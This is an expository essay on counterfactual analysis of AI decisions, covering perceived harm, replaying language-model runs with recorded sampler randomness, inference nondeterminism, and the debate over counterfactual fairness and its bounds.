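Blame often depends on whether someone knew that they were causing harm. Bellot and colleagues define the harm an AI perceives in an action a as its expected counterfactual harm, relative to a default d, in the AI's own model. They state that if outcomes are either 0 or 1 and the AI is grounded, this harm lies between

max{0, P(Y_a=1) + P(Y_d=1) − 1} and min{P(Y_a=1), P(Y_d=1)}

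That formula can't be right, because it gives the limits for the share of patients who would recover either way. If the treatment cures everyone and the default cures half, the formula puts both limits on harm at 0.5, although a treatment that never fails can't harm anybody by this definition. In the running example, with recovery rates of 0.8 with treatment and 0.5 without it, the formula puts the harm between 0.3 and 0.5, even though only 20% of patients die after treatment. The formula appears in both the June 2025 preprint and the July 2025 conference proceedings.

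The mistake is using the success rate of a instead of its failure rate, since harmed patients are those who do badly under a. Replacing P(Y_a=1) with P(Y_a=0) gives the limits that Tian and Pearl proved for actual harm, which are 0 and 0.2 for treatment 2. The limits on perceived and actual harm match because a grounded AI's model can be any model that fits the trials. An auditor who sees only the AI's prescriptions therefore can't tell whether it believes that treatment 2 kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, or that it kills a fifth of all patients this way.

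A harm-averse AI reveals slightly more, because its choices depend on the harm it perceives, h. If only treatment 2 is in stock, the AI prescribes it when the gain of 0.3 in the recovery rate exceeds λh. An AI that withholds the treatment might have λ=2 and believe that h is 0.16, or have λ=4 and believe that h is 0.08. An auditor could add a small penalty or reward for treating and find the point at which the AI changes its decision, but this would measure only the product λh. If the designers had set λ, the auditor could divide the product by λ to find h.

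### What stronger evidence could reveal

Bellot and colleagues justify assuming that an AI has a causal model by citing three results about when agents must have one. The same results suggest how an observer could learn more about the model.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that performs nearly optimally across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If the agent is optimal, the model is exact. The result also implies that an observer can recover the model by watching how the agent adapts to the changes.

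The blood pressure example shows how this could work. Suppose that the AI has to choose one drug for everyone, and that an experimenter raises the blood pressure of a random fraction q of patients. Under normal conditions, drug B works for 20 percentage points more patients than drug A. With raised blood pressure, the second model says that it works for 40 percentage points fewer. An AI with the second model therefore switches to drug A when

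0.2(1 − q) − 0.4q < 0, or q > 1/3

An AI with the first model never switches. The value of q at which an AI switches drugs therefore shows how much worse it expects drug B to be when blood pressure is raised.

But this works only for beliefs about the results of interventions. No amount of adaptation would reveal which of the three allergy models an AI uses, so it would not reveal how much harm the AI perceives either.

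*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves the second result, that any agent able to generalise across many different multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. The better the agent performs, or the more complex its goals, the more accurate the model has to be. However, a model can predict what follows from each action without determining what would have happened to the same patient under a different action.

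Halpern and Piermont go further because they consider a richer set of choices. Their agent ranks conditional actions of the form "if φ then A, otherwise B", where φ can mention the background factors. In the coin example, suppose the agent wants Y to be 1 and compares two actions:

- If the coin lands 1, set A to 1.
- If the coin lands 1, set A to 1 and also set Y to 1.

An agent with model 1 is indifferent between the two actions, because it believes that Y would be 1 anyway. With model 2, it prefers the second action, because it believes that Y would otherwise be 0. A single comparison between the actions therefore distinguishes the two models, which no experiment on A and Y could do.

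Halpern and Piermont prove that an agent's preferences determine a unique causal model if and only if they satisfy a condition called *strong definiteness*. The condition requires that, after any intervention in any situation the agent considers possible, each remaining variable has exactly one value that the agent wouldn't mind someone forcing on it, which is the value the agent expects. The condition fails if the agent doesn't care about some variable. Bob doesn't care about Alice's car, so forcing it to survive or to burn makes no difference to him, and we can't tell from his preferences whether he knew that the fire would destroy it.

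Conditional actions could in principle reveal perceived harm too, because φ can also refer to what would happen without the intervention. If an AI that gives everyone treatment 2 could undo the treatment for every patient who dies, the recovery rate in its model would rise from 0.8 to 0.8 + h. The largest reduction in the recovery rate it would accept in exchange for this option is therefore h, which is exactly the harm it perceives. Nobody can actually offer this option, because it is too late to withhold the drug once a patient has died.

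Bellot and colleagues caution that an AI system's statements may not match its behaviour. If we asked a language model how many of the patients who died would have lived without treatment, we could not check its answer against any real choice.

Researchers can look inside the network instead of relying on what the system reports. Bellot and colleagues cite research on a network trained on the moves of Othello, a board game. The network developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves. A similar search in a medical AI might find a representation of a patient's current condition. But to infer perceived harm, researchers would have to find a representation of how the same patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related, and training on patient records does not require the network to develop one.

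## Does re-running an AI system settle what it would have done?

An AI system's behaviour may not reveal what it believes about a patient's alternatives, but an auditor can often find out what the system would have done with different information. The system is a program, so the auditor can run it again on a changed patient file. The replay changes only the input and keeps the system's weights (the numbers it learned in training), random numbers and numerical conditions the same. This fixes the background factors behind the system's choice and so removes the ambiguity between causal models.

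### What a replay needs

Most research on replay concerns large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network gives every possible next token a probability, and separate code called the sampler then uses random numbers to pick one.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a structural causal model. The network and the sampler are fixed functions, so the only background factors are the prompt and the random numbers. Someone who has recorded the random numbers can skip the first of Pearl's three steps, which is to infer the background factors. They only have to change the input and recompute the output.

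To replay a run exactly, an auditor needs:

- the model's weights and all the text it received
- the sampler, its settings and the random numbers it used for each token
- the same hardware and software, because these affect how the computer rounds numbers
- the results of every search, database query or other tool that the system used.

Reusing the random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random numbers, doesn't always give each token the same random number as before. If an auditor changes a word halfway through an answer and restarts the system from there, the same seed starts the sequence over, so the remaining tokens get the numbers that were used at the start of the answer. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by saving the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes very little memory.

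Nobody can re-run a human's decision in this way. A hospital could show a doctor the corrected file, but the doctor would already have seen the first file and perhaps the patient's death.

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) proves that experiments can sample some counterfactual distributions directly, such as how people who would choose one option fare under another. It also proves that experiments can never sample the same person's outcomes under two different actions, assuming that a person can go through each causal mechanism only once. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim) uses this division to develop causal diagrams whose assumptions experiments could refute. An auditor can repeat the same step of a program any number of times if its random numbers are saved, so Raghavan and Bareinboim's assumption doesn't apply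 to an AI system's choice, though it still applies to the patient.

### How random numbers become choices

Suppose a language model recommends treatment A, treatment B or no treatment with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The patient's file contained an error, and with the correct file the probabilities would have been 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The model recommended treatment A. What would it have recommended with the correct file?

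A classical sampler adds up the probabilities in a fixed order and draws a random number between 0 and 1. In the order A, B, C, it picks A if the number is below 0.5. With the correct file, it picks A only if the number is below 0.3, and B if it is between 0.3 and 0.8. So 40% of the runs that chose A, those with numbers between 0.3 and 0.5, would have chosen B with the correct file.

If the order is A, C, B instead, then with the correct file C covers the numbers from 0.3 to 0.5, and the same 40% of runs would have chosen C.

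The Gumbel-max sampler, which uses the same method as the Gumbel-max model described earlier, adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each option's probability and picks the highest total. A sampler could also draw an unrelated random number for every new input. The table shows what the runs that chose A would have chosen with the correct file:

| Sampler | A again | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
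| Cumulative probabilities, order A, B, C | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Cumulative probabilities, order A, C, B | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Gumbel-max | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Unrelated random number for each input | 30% | 50% | 20% |

For each file, all four samplers produce the same output probabilities, so counting the model's answers cannot distinguish them. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that this is the usual difference between interventions and counterfactuals. The output probabilities alone are consistent with anything from 0 to 100% of the runs that chose A with the faulty file switching to B with the correct one. They do imply that at least 40% of those runs would have switched to another answer, because 50% of all runs choose A with the faulty file and only 30% do with the correct one.

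### Is the actual sampler the right one?

There is a strong case for using the sampler that was running if the question is what a particular run would have produced. Its code determines the output, just as the wiring of a betting machine determines what a different guess would have won. If the log shows that the sampler used the order A, B, C and drew 0.45, the model would have recommended B had it been given the correct file.

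The claim is weaker if the question is whom to blame. The order of the options may come from an arbitrary list of tokens. Two hospitals could use systems that differ only in this order, and an investigator would conclude that the same error steered patients away from treatment 2 at one hospital and away from the option of no treatment at the other. Blaming the hospitals differently for this would be odd.

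Ravfogel and colleagues prefer the Gumbel-max sampler because it doesn't depend on the order of the options and because it satisfies counterfactual stability, the assumption that an outcome switches only to one whose probability rose by a larger factor. They add that if a sampler adds independent random numbers from one distribution to the options' scores and picks the highest total, those numbers must be Gumbel-distributed to give the language model's probabilities when there are more than two options.

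This result assumes that a sampler works by adding random numbers to scores, and doesn't show that it has to. Ravfogel and colleagues justify the assumption mainly by its long use in theories of human choice, and they acknowledge that other samplers also satisfy stability. A more practical justification applies to systems that already sample this way. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a reproducible mode that samples with Gumbel noise in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. In this mode, the actual sampler is also the one that Ravfogel and colleagues recommend.

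Even the Gumbel-max sampler can give misleading answers, because it attaches random numbers to tokens, not to their meanings. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that replaying a run this way always makes the observed token more likely. Suppose a model recommends treatment 1 to 60% of patients and treatment 2 to 40%, whatever order the prompt lists them in, and answers "X" for the first treatment listed or "Y" for the second. The original prompt lists treatment 1 first, and the model answers "X". If an auditor replays the run with the list reversed, the probability of "X", which now means treatment 2, is two-thirds, compared with 40% in a fresh run.

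The probability of "X" falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so two-thirds of the runs that answered "X" would answer "X" again. But "X" now means treatment 2, so the replay implies that reversing the list would have changed the treatment for two-thirds of these patients, although the order has no effect on how often the model recommends each treatment. If the random numbers were assigned to the treatments instead of the letters, reversing the list would not change any patient's treatment.

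It therefore seems best to reconstruct a run with the system's actual sampler, but to judge the system's designers by its output probabilities. In the first example, the error in the file raised the probability of recommending treatment 1 from 0.3 to 0.5, whichever sampler the system used.

### Experiments with counterfactual text

Chatzi and colleagues tested their method on two small language models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a magical island. The researchers changed the captain's name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The story stayed almost the same until the captain found the island. Lyra's treasure then vanished and left her in tears, while Maeve was reunited with her lost love. With new random numbers, the story diverged after a few tokens.

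They then replaced one random token in each of the models' answers to 2,000 questions, twice per answer. The text after the replacement stayed closer to the original when they reused the random numbers than when they drew new ones. In a further test on Llama, reusing the random numbers with the cumulative sampler also kept the text closer to the original than drawing new ones, but not as close as with the Gumbel-max sampler. The choice of sampler therefore measurably affects real text as well as invented examples.

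In another experiment, Llama generated census records for 114 fictional people. The median income was the same for men and women. Chatzi and colleagues then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of each record after it. Most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. Ordinary reruns with new random numbers would also show the average effect of such a change. The replay adds a comparison for each fictional person, and that comparison depends on the sampler.

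Ravfogel and colleagues address the harder case where nobody recorded the random numbers. For each token in a text, their method draws random scores for all the possible tokens, on the condition that the observed token scores highest. It then works out the random numbers behind these scores and reuses them in a changed model. The method assumes the Gumbel-max sampler and gives a range of possible answers instead of one. In the treatment example, it would produce the percentages in the Gumbel-max row but could not show which of them applied to a particular patient.

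Their experiments changed the model's weights instead of its input, which can help show whether an earlier version of a system would have made the same mistake. They edited GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They then generated counterfactual versions of 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris. The museum was in Rome in 54.6% of these versions, while 45.4% still mentioned Paris.

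The edit also changed unrelated details. In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108. Across 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences, mostly unrelated to the edit, 10–15% of the text typically differed from the original. An investigator who replays an incident without a software update should therefore expect the update to have had side effects, and can't assume that its intended purpose explains the difference.

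### Runs that don't repeat

All of this assumes that a system gives the same output when nothing has changed, which is often false in practice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with downloadable weights. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the most probable token instead of sampling at random.

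Across 1,000 runs, the model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as the physicist's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

An AI system re-run on the same input can give a different answer because of rounding and server load. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. If a computer starts with 10^20, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10^20 before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the system.

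These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers from Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct with and without batching. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first differing token, most had almost nothing in common.

Rounding can also affect replays at temperatures above zero, where the sampler uses random numbers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests treating irreproducibility as a shift in token probabilities. In the treatment example, suppose the sampler uses the order A, B, C and the recorded random number is 0.2999. If rounding lowers the probability of A with the correct file from 0.3 to 0.2998, the replay recommends B instead of A.

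An auditor should first replay a run without changing anything. If the output differs from the original, a different result after correcting the file might be due to rounding rather than the correction.

Engineers have developed several ways to make runs repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order for any batch size, after which all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, keep most of the standard calculations but control the size of the batch. The methods differ mainly in their cost:

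| Method | How it works | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Add numbers in the same order for every batch size | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 short answers |
| LMSYS | A faster version of the same approach | 34% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues | Generate text normally, recheck it in blocks of fixed size, and go back if a token differs | Roughly in proportion to the share of requests that need to be repeatable |
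| Zhao and colleagues | Process each prompt alone, then fill every batch to the same size while generating the answer | 32.6 milliseconds for one generation step, compared with 19.4 normally and 88.4 with a fixed order of addition |

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility is a tractable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit. The results support this, but they help an investigator only if the operator prepared in advance. Exactly repeating a run from an ordinary server could require the requests that other users were sending at the time, which the operator may not have kept or may not be free to share.

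The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues also doesn't cover changes in hardware, software version or number format. The Tesla verdict came six years after the crash, and an operator facing a similar delay would have to keep a working copy of the old system for that long.

Gond and colleagues list auditing among the tasks that need repeatable inference, but they wrote in January 2026 that people mostly used it for debugging and verification, not for serving real users. Incidents in ordinary commercial services were therefore probably difficult to replay exactly then, even though the methods existed.

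### How the world would have responded

Even a perfect replay shows only what the system would have done. Suppose the patient in the treatment example died after treatment 1, and a replay shows that the model would have recommended treatment 2 if given the correct file. The replay doesn't show whether the patient would have survived with treatment 2.

The original causal model of the two treatments gives an 80% chance that treatment 2 would have saved the patient. But the trials are compatible with any chance from 0 to 100%, and re-running the AI system can't narrow this range.

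If the auditor doesn't know the random number, the sampler adds to the uncertainty, even when the patient, the trials and the error are the same. With the order A, B, C, there is a 40% chance that the AI would have recommended treatment 2. In the original causal model, the chance that the patient would have survived without the error is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. With the order A, C, B, the only alternative recommendation is no treatment. A patient who died after treatment 1 would also have died untreated in that causal model, so the chance is 0. The Gumbel-max sampler gives about 27%.

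A replay can settle whether an error in the file harmed the patient when the system's choice stays the same. If the model would have recommended treatment 1 with the correct file too, the error made no difference to the patient, provided that it could affect the patient only through the recommendation. This could help a company defend itself against a claim. The replay would show only that the error didn't cause the recommendation, not that treatment 1 was a good choice.

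The proviso often fails when other people are involved. A clinician who read the correct file might have overruled the recommendation, whatever it was. Nobody can restore the clinician's state of mind and repeat the decision, so the auditor has to rely on a causal model of how clinicians behave.

Systems that use tools raise the same problem within a single run. An auditor can reuse the recorded results until the replayed system makes a request that the original didn't make. If the new request is a database search, the auditor can run it on a saved copy of the database. If it is an email to a colleague, there is no recorded reply, so what the system would have done after reading one is uncertain too. The auditor can therefore be most confident about the system's first different action, and often less confident about later ones.

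Markets are similar, unless the trades are too small to move prices, as Alice's were. If an AI system sold enough shares to lower the price, a replay might show that it would have kept them if it had had better information, but not how other traders would have responded. A replay could in principle include those traders if they were also AI systems and their operators had kept complete records, but competitors would have to cooperate.

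Researchers can avoid these problems by simulating the whole environment. Richens and colleagues say in *Counterfactual harm* that simulations allow counterfactuals to be measured. A developer can reset a simulated patient, keep the same random numbers and try another treatment. An agent can therefore learn from the harm it causes in each simulated case.

The measurements are exact, but they describe the simulator. Two developers could build simulators that reproduce the same trial results but differ in which patients are allergic to treatment 2. An agent with the same harm aversion could then learn to prescribe the treatment in one simulator and withhold it in the other.

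## What does the dispute over counterfactual fairness show?

An auditor who suspects an AI system of discrimination can rerun a decision after changing the applicant's recorded race or sex. But this leaves the rest of the file unchanged, including test scores and addresses that might have been different had the applicant belonged to another group. Fairness researchers have argued since 2017 about how to account for those differences. They face the same ambiguity as researchers who study harm, and some of their solutions also apply to harm.

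### The definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Write G for the group, X for the person's other recorded traits and D for the decision. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if, for all traits x, groups g and g', and decisions d,

P(D_{g'}=d | X=x, G=g) = P(D_g=d | X=x, G=g)

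Here D_{g'} is the decision the person would have received as a member of group g'. Both sides describe people whose actual traits are x, but on the left those traits may change along with the group.

Ignoring group membership isn't enough to make a rule fair. Suppose an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one ethnic group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that looks only at the car overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, the insurer can avoid this by using both the car and the ethnic group, which gives the same prices as using aggressiveness directly.

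Kusner and colleagues prove that a rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only factors that group membership doesn't affect. The designer needs a causal model to find or estimate those factors. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a later survey by researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, concedes that one usually can't verify the model's equations.

### A test score that works like the coin

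Suppose a college admits everyone whose test score X is 1 and rejects everyone whose score is 0. There are two groups, 0 and 1, and a fair coin flip sets e to 0 or 1 for each applicant. In model 1, X = e for everyone. In model 2, X = e for group 0 and X = 1−e for group 1. These are the two coin models with group in place of action. In both models, half of each group scores 1, so the college admits half of each group.

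If a member of group 0 scored 1, the coin landed 1. If the same applicant had been in group 1, they would still have scored 1 in model 1, but in model 2 they would have scored 0 and been turned away. The same reasoning applies to every applicant, so the college's rule is fair to everyone in model 1 and unfair to everyone in model 2.

A fair rule in model 2 would have to follow the coin by admitting members of group 0 who score 1 and members of group 1 who score 0, but that rule would be unfair to everyone in model 1.

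*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves a general version of this. If group membership affects a trait that affects the decision, observational data and a diagram of what causes what cannot determine the quantities behind counterfactual fairness, even if there are no hidden common causes. Experiments wouldn't help either because, as De Lara points out, even if people agreed on a way to assign race at random, nobody would ever see how the same person would have fared with a different race.

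### Groups and individuals

Some counterfactuals about whole groups do have answers, however. Suppose that each group makes up half the population, and that 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 score 1. How many members of group 0 would have scored 1 as members of group 1? Write X_1 for the score a person would have as a member of group 1. Actual members of group 1 already have this score, so

P(X_1=1) = P(G=1) P(X=1 | G=1) + P(G=0) P(X_1=1 | G=0)

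Rearranging gives

P(X_1=1 | G=0) = [P(X_1=1) − P(G=1) P(X=1 | G=1)] / P(G=0)

On the right, P(X_1=1) is the share of people who would score 1 if an experimenter could put everyone in group 1. The other terms come from observation. If the experiment gave 60%, the answer would be (0.6 − 0.3)/0.5 = 60%, so group membership would explain the whole gap. If it gave 50%, the answer would be 40%, and the gap would come from something else, such as a neighbourhood linked to both group and score.

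*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) uses the same decomposition, which works because there are only two groups. With three groups, the equation would have two unknowns.

Kusner and colleagues' criterion is harder to check because it looks separately at people with each score, and group membership may affect the score. For a member of group 0 who scored 0, it depends on the chance that this same person would have scored 1 in group 1. That involves both of the person's potential scores, and no experiment reveals both. If group membership explains the whole gap, the data allow these ranges:

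| Members of group 0 who actually scored | Share who would have scored 1 in group 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% to 100% |
| 1 | 0% to 100% |

The average effect is exactly 20 percentage points in every compatible model. The college's rule is unfair to at least a third of the members of group 0 whom it rejected, but the data don't show which ones.

### What an AI system believes about fairness

Bellot and colleagues ask whether an observer can tell if an AI system believes that its own decisions are fair. Let Y be the utility, between 0 and 1, that the AI tries to maximise. For people in group 0 with features c, the perceived fairness gap of a decision d is

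E[Y_{d,1} | G=0, c] − E[Y_d | G=0, c]

calculated in the AI's own causal model. It measures how much better the AI thinks these people would have done as members of group 1.

They prove that if the observed average utility of these people is m, the gap could be anything from −m to 1−m. With an average of 0.8, it lies between −0.8 and 0.2. The range is always 1 wide and always includes zero, so an observer can't tell whether the AI believes it is unfair or close to fair.

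This case resembles the coin example but has a different cause. The observer's data show the outcomes of each of the AI's decisions and contain no interventions on group membership. The proof uses two extreme models that leave actual members of group 1 as they are. Anyone moved into group 1 gets a utility of 0 in one model and 1 in the other. An experiment that moved people between groups would distinguish the two models.

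If group membership doesn't affect the features c, one more number would determine the gap. Suppose the groups are equally large, with average utilities of 0.8 for group 0 and 0.6 for group 1, and the AI correctly predicts an average of 0.7 if everyone belonged to group 1. By the formula above, members of group 0 would average (0.7 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.8 if they belonged to group 1. This equals their actual average, so the gap is zero. The coin example's ambiguity arises only if group membership affects some of the features in c.

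Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, which they define as the effect of group membership on utility when all other features stay fixed. They note that behaviour limits the possible values of this measure, but the limits are weak. By their formulas, the range of possible values has a width of 2 − P(c), where P(c) is the share of people with features c. The range is therefore never narrower than 1, and it always includes zero, so behaviour alone can't prove direct discrimination either.

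### Bounds on unfairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) responded to the ambiguity by calculating limits on how unfair a rule could be. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (2021) calculates a simple limit of this kind by setting every trait that group membership affects to the value that leads to the lowest result, and then to the value that leads to the highest.

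Suppose the college now admits 30% of applicants who score 0 and 90% of those who score 1. For a member of group 0 who scored 0, this method puts the chance of admission as a member of group 1 between 30% and 90%. *PC-Fairness* (2019) finds the tightest possible limits by searching all compatible causal models. If the groups' scores differ as in the table, at least a third of these applicants would have scored 1 as members of group 1, so the range narrows to between 50% and 90%. Since their actual chance is 30%, this proves that the rule is unfair to them. In the coin example, where both groups have the same scores, the range stays at 30% to 90%.

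Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, applied a related method to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They sampled causal models that fit the data and reported the range covering 95% of the samples. For women, changing sex to male would have changed the chance of a high risk score by these amounts:

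| Prior charges | Current charge | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | Misdemeanour | +8 to +47 |
| 2 or fewer | Felony | −6 to +31 |
| More than 2 | Misdemeanour | −36 to +7 |
| More than 2 | Felony | −41 to −2 |

Two of the four ranges include zero. The ranges also depend on the probabilities the researchers initially gave the models, so some compatible models may fall outside them.

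Black defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high COMPAS score. Rho and colleagues based their causal diagram partly on the data and partly on background assumptions. In this diagram, no path leads from race to the score, so the effect of race is exactly zero. COMPAS therefore counts as fair by Kusner and colleagues' definition, and the whole gap comes from hidden common causes, such as where people live. Rho and colleagues argue that the gap is unfair anyway.

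### Choosing among the models

Russell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision rule should be approximately fair under several causal models at once, an idea that *Counterfactual Fairness* (Choi, 2020) presents alongside the original definition. In the coin example, only rules that ignore the score are fair in both models. If the college uses only scores and allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points, a high score can raise an applicant's chance of admission by at most 10 points. If model 1 is true, the college loses most of the value of its test without treating anyone more fairly.

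*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) addresses a different weakness: a designer may have overlooked a hidden factor that affects several variables at once. According to *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024), it measures how much a fairness verdict changes if such factors exist. But neither coin model contains one, so varying the strength of hidden factors wouldn't reveal the disagreement between the two models.

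Other researchers select a single model. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), a method for detecting discrimination, assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that noise is additive. Each person then stays the same amount above or below average, as in the first of the two drug-dose models. Someone who scored 20 points above one group's average would have scored 20 points above the other's, though researchers can't test this with the data.

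In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) construct counterfactuals without specifying a causal model. Because changing only the sex in a tall man's file describes a very unusual woman, they pair the whole distribution of men with that of women so that the total squared distance between paired people is as small as possible. A tall man's counterpart is then a woman who is tall for a woman. They prove that these pairs match the counterfactuals of some causal models, including common linear ones with additive noise.

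In the coin example, the closest pairing matches high scores with high scores and low with low, so the college's rule counts as fair even if model 2 is true. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) builds a similar preference into neural networks, with a penalty that keeps counterfactuals close to the facts when the data don't determine them. The paper reports that the results fit intuition better. But a preference for small changes isn't evidence that belonging to another group would have changed little.

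A more cautious approach is to check first whether the data and the diagram determine the answer. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026), which describes a tool for fairness audits, says one must establish that they do before evaluating a fairness measure. The check seems especially important when a language model writes the report, because readers may not notice that a precise figure depends on an untestable assumption.

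### Does the criterion reduce to equal rates?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that this machinery is unnecessary. Demographic parity means that each group receives a favourable decision at the same rate, which anyone can check by counting. They argue that every counterfactually fair rule satisfies parity, and that a trivial change makes any rule satisfying parity counterfactually fair.

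The first claim holds if group membership shares no hidden causes with the other variables. Under a fair rule, members of group 0 would have been admitted at the same rate if they had belonged to group 1. Without shared hidden causes, that rate is also the actual rate for group 1, so the two groups' rates must be equal. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this for a well-known dataset on university admissions.

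The claim can fail when there are hidden causes. If neighbourhood explains the whole gap between scores of 40% and 60%, and group membership affects nobody's score, admitting people by score is counterfactually fair but violates parity. COMPAS is another example if Rho and colleagues' diagram is correct.

Silva (2024) raises a deeper problem with the second claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replying that for any rule satisfying parity, one can find a causal model that fits the data and makes the rule unfair. Model 2 is such a model for the college's original rule, which admits half of each group. The rule needs no change under model 1, but under model 2 the college would have to swap the accepted and rejected members of group 1.

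Rosenblatt and Witter aim to preserve the order of individuals within each group, which would forbid the swap. That may be sensible, but in the coin example it amounts to choosing model 1. They also found that two simple methods outperformed three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness on several datasets. This is a good reason to doubt those algorithms, but it doesn't show that the two definitions are equivalent.

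Silva's reply seems decisive on this point, although *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still treats the equivalence as established. Parity remains a useful partial test. If there are no hidden causes, unequal rates prove that a rule is counterfactually unfair, but equal rates don't prove that it is fair. Parity alone could also be inadequate in court because, according to De Lara, French law recognises fairness only at the level of individuals.

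### From fairness to harm

The bounds used for fairness apply to harm almost unchanged, because the range of harm from a treatment is calculated the same way. Requiring fairness under several models resembles the worst-case rule for harm and is similarly cautious. Sensitivity analysis for hidden causes is less useful for harm, because a randomised trial already prevents hidden causes from affecting who gets the treatment.

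Choosing the closest counterfactual can understate harm. In the running example, this choice assumes that everyone who would recover untreated would also recover with treatment. Both treatments then have an expected harm of zero, the lowest figure the trials allow, so a harm-averse agent would regard them as completely safe.

The comparison with harm also fails at an earlier step, because a hospital can assign treatments at random but nobody can assign race at random, and it is unclear what doing so would mean. Changing an applicant's race on the day they apply would not affect their schooling, but changing it at birth might. Kusner and colleagues add that if race is a protected attribute, the mother's race should usually be one too, so the imagined change can extend to a person's ancestors.

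The formula for group-level effects therefore requires a number, P(X_1=1), that experiments may be unable to provide. Researchers can estimate it from observational data only by making assumptions about hidden causes. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes keeping the person's group as it is and looking for other circumstances that could explain a different outcome. This avoids the undefined intervention on protected attributes, but it answers a different question from the one Kusner and colleagues asked.

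Fairness is easier to audit than harm in one respect, because the outcome is the AI system's own decision. An auditor can rerun the system with every score the applicant might have had and with each group entered in the applicant's file. If the decision never changes, it was fair to that applicant in every causal model, provided that the file contains everything the system uses. No similar test exists for harm when the outcome is a patient's recovery.
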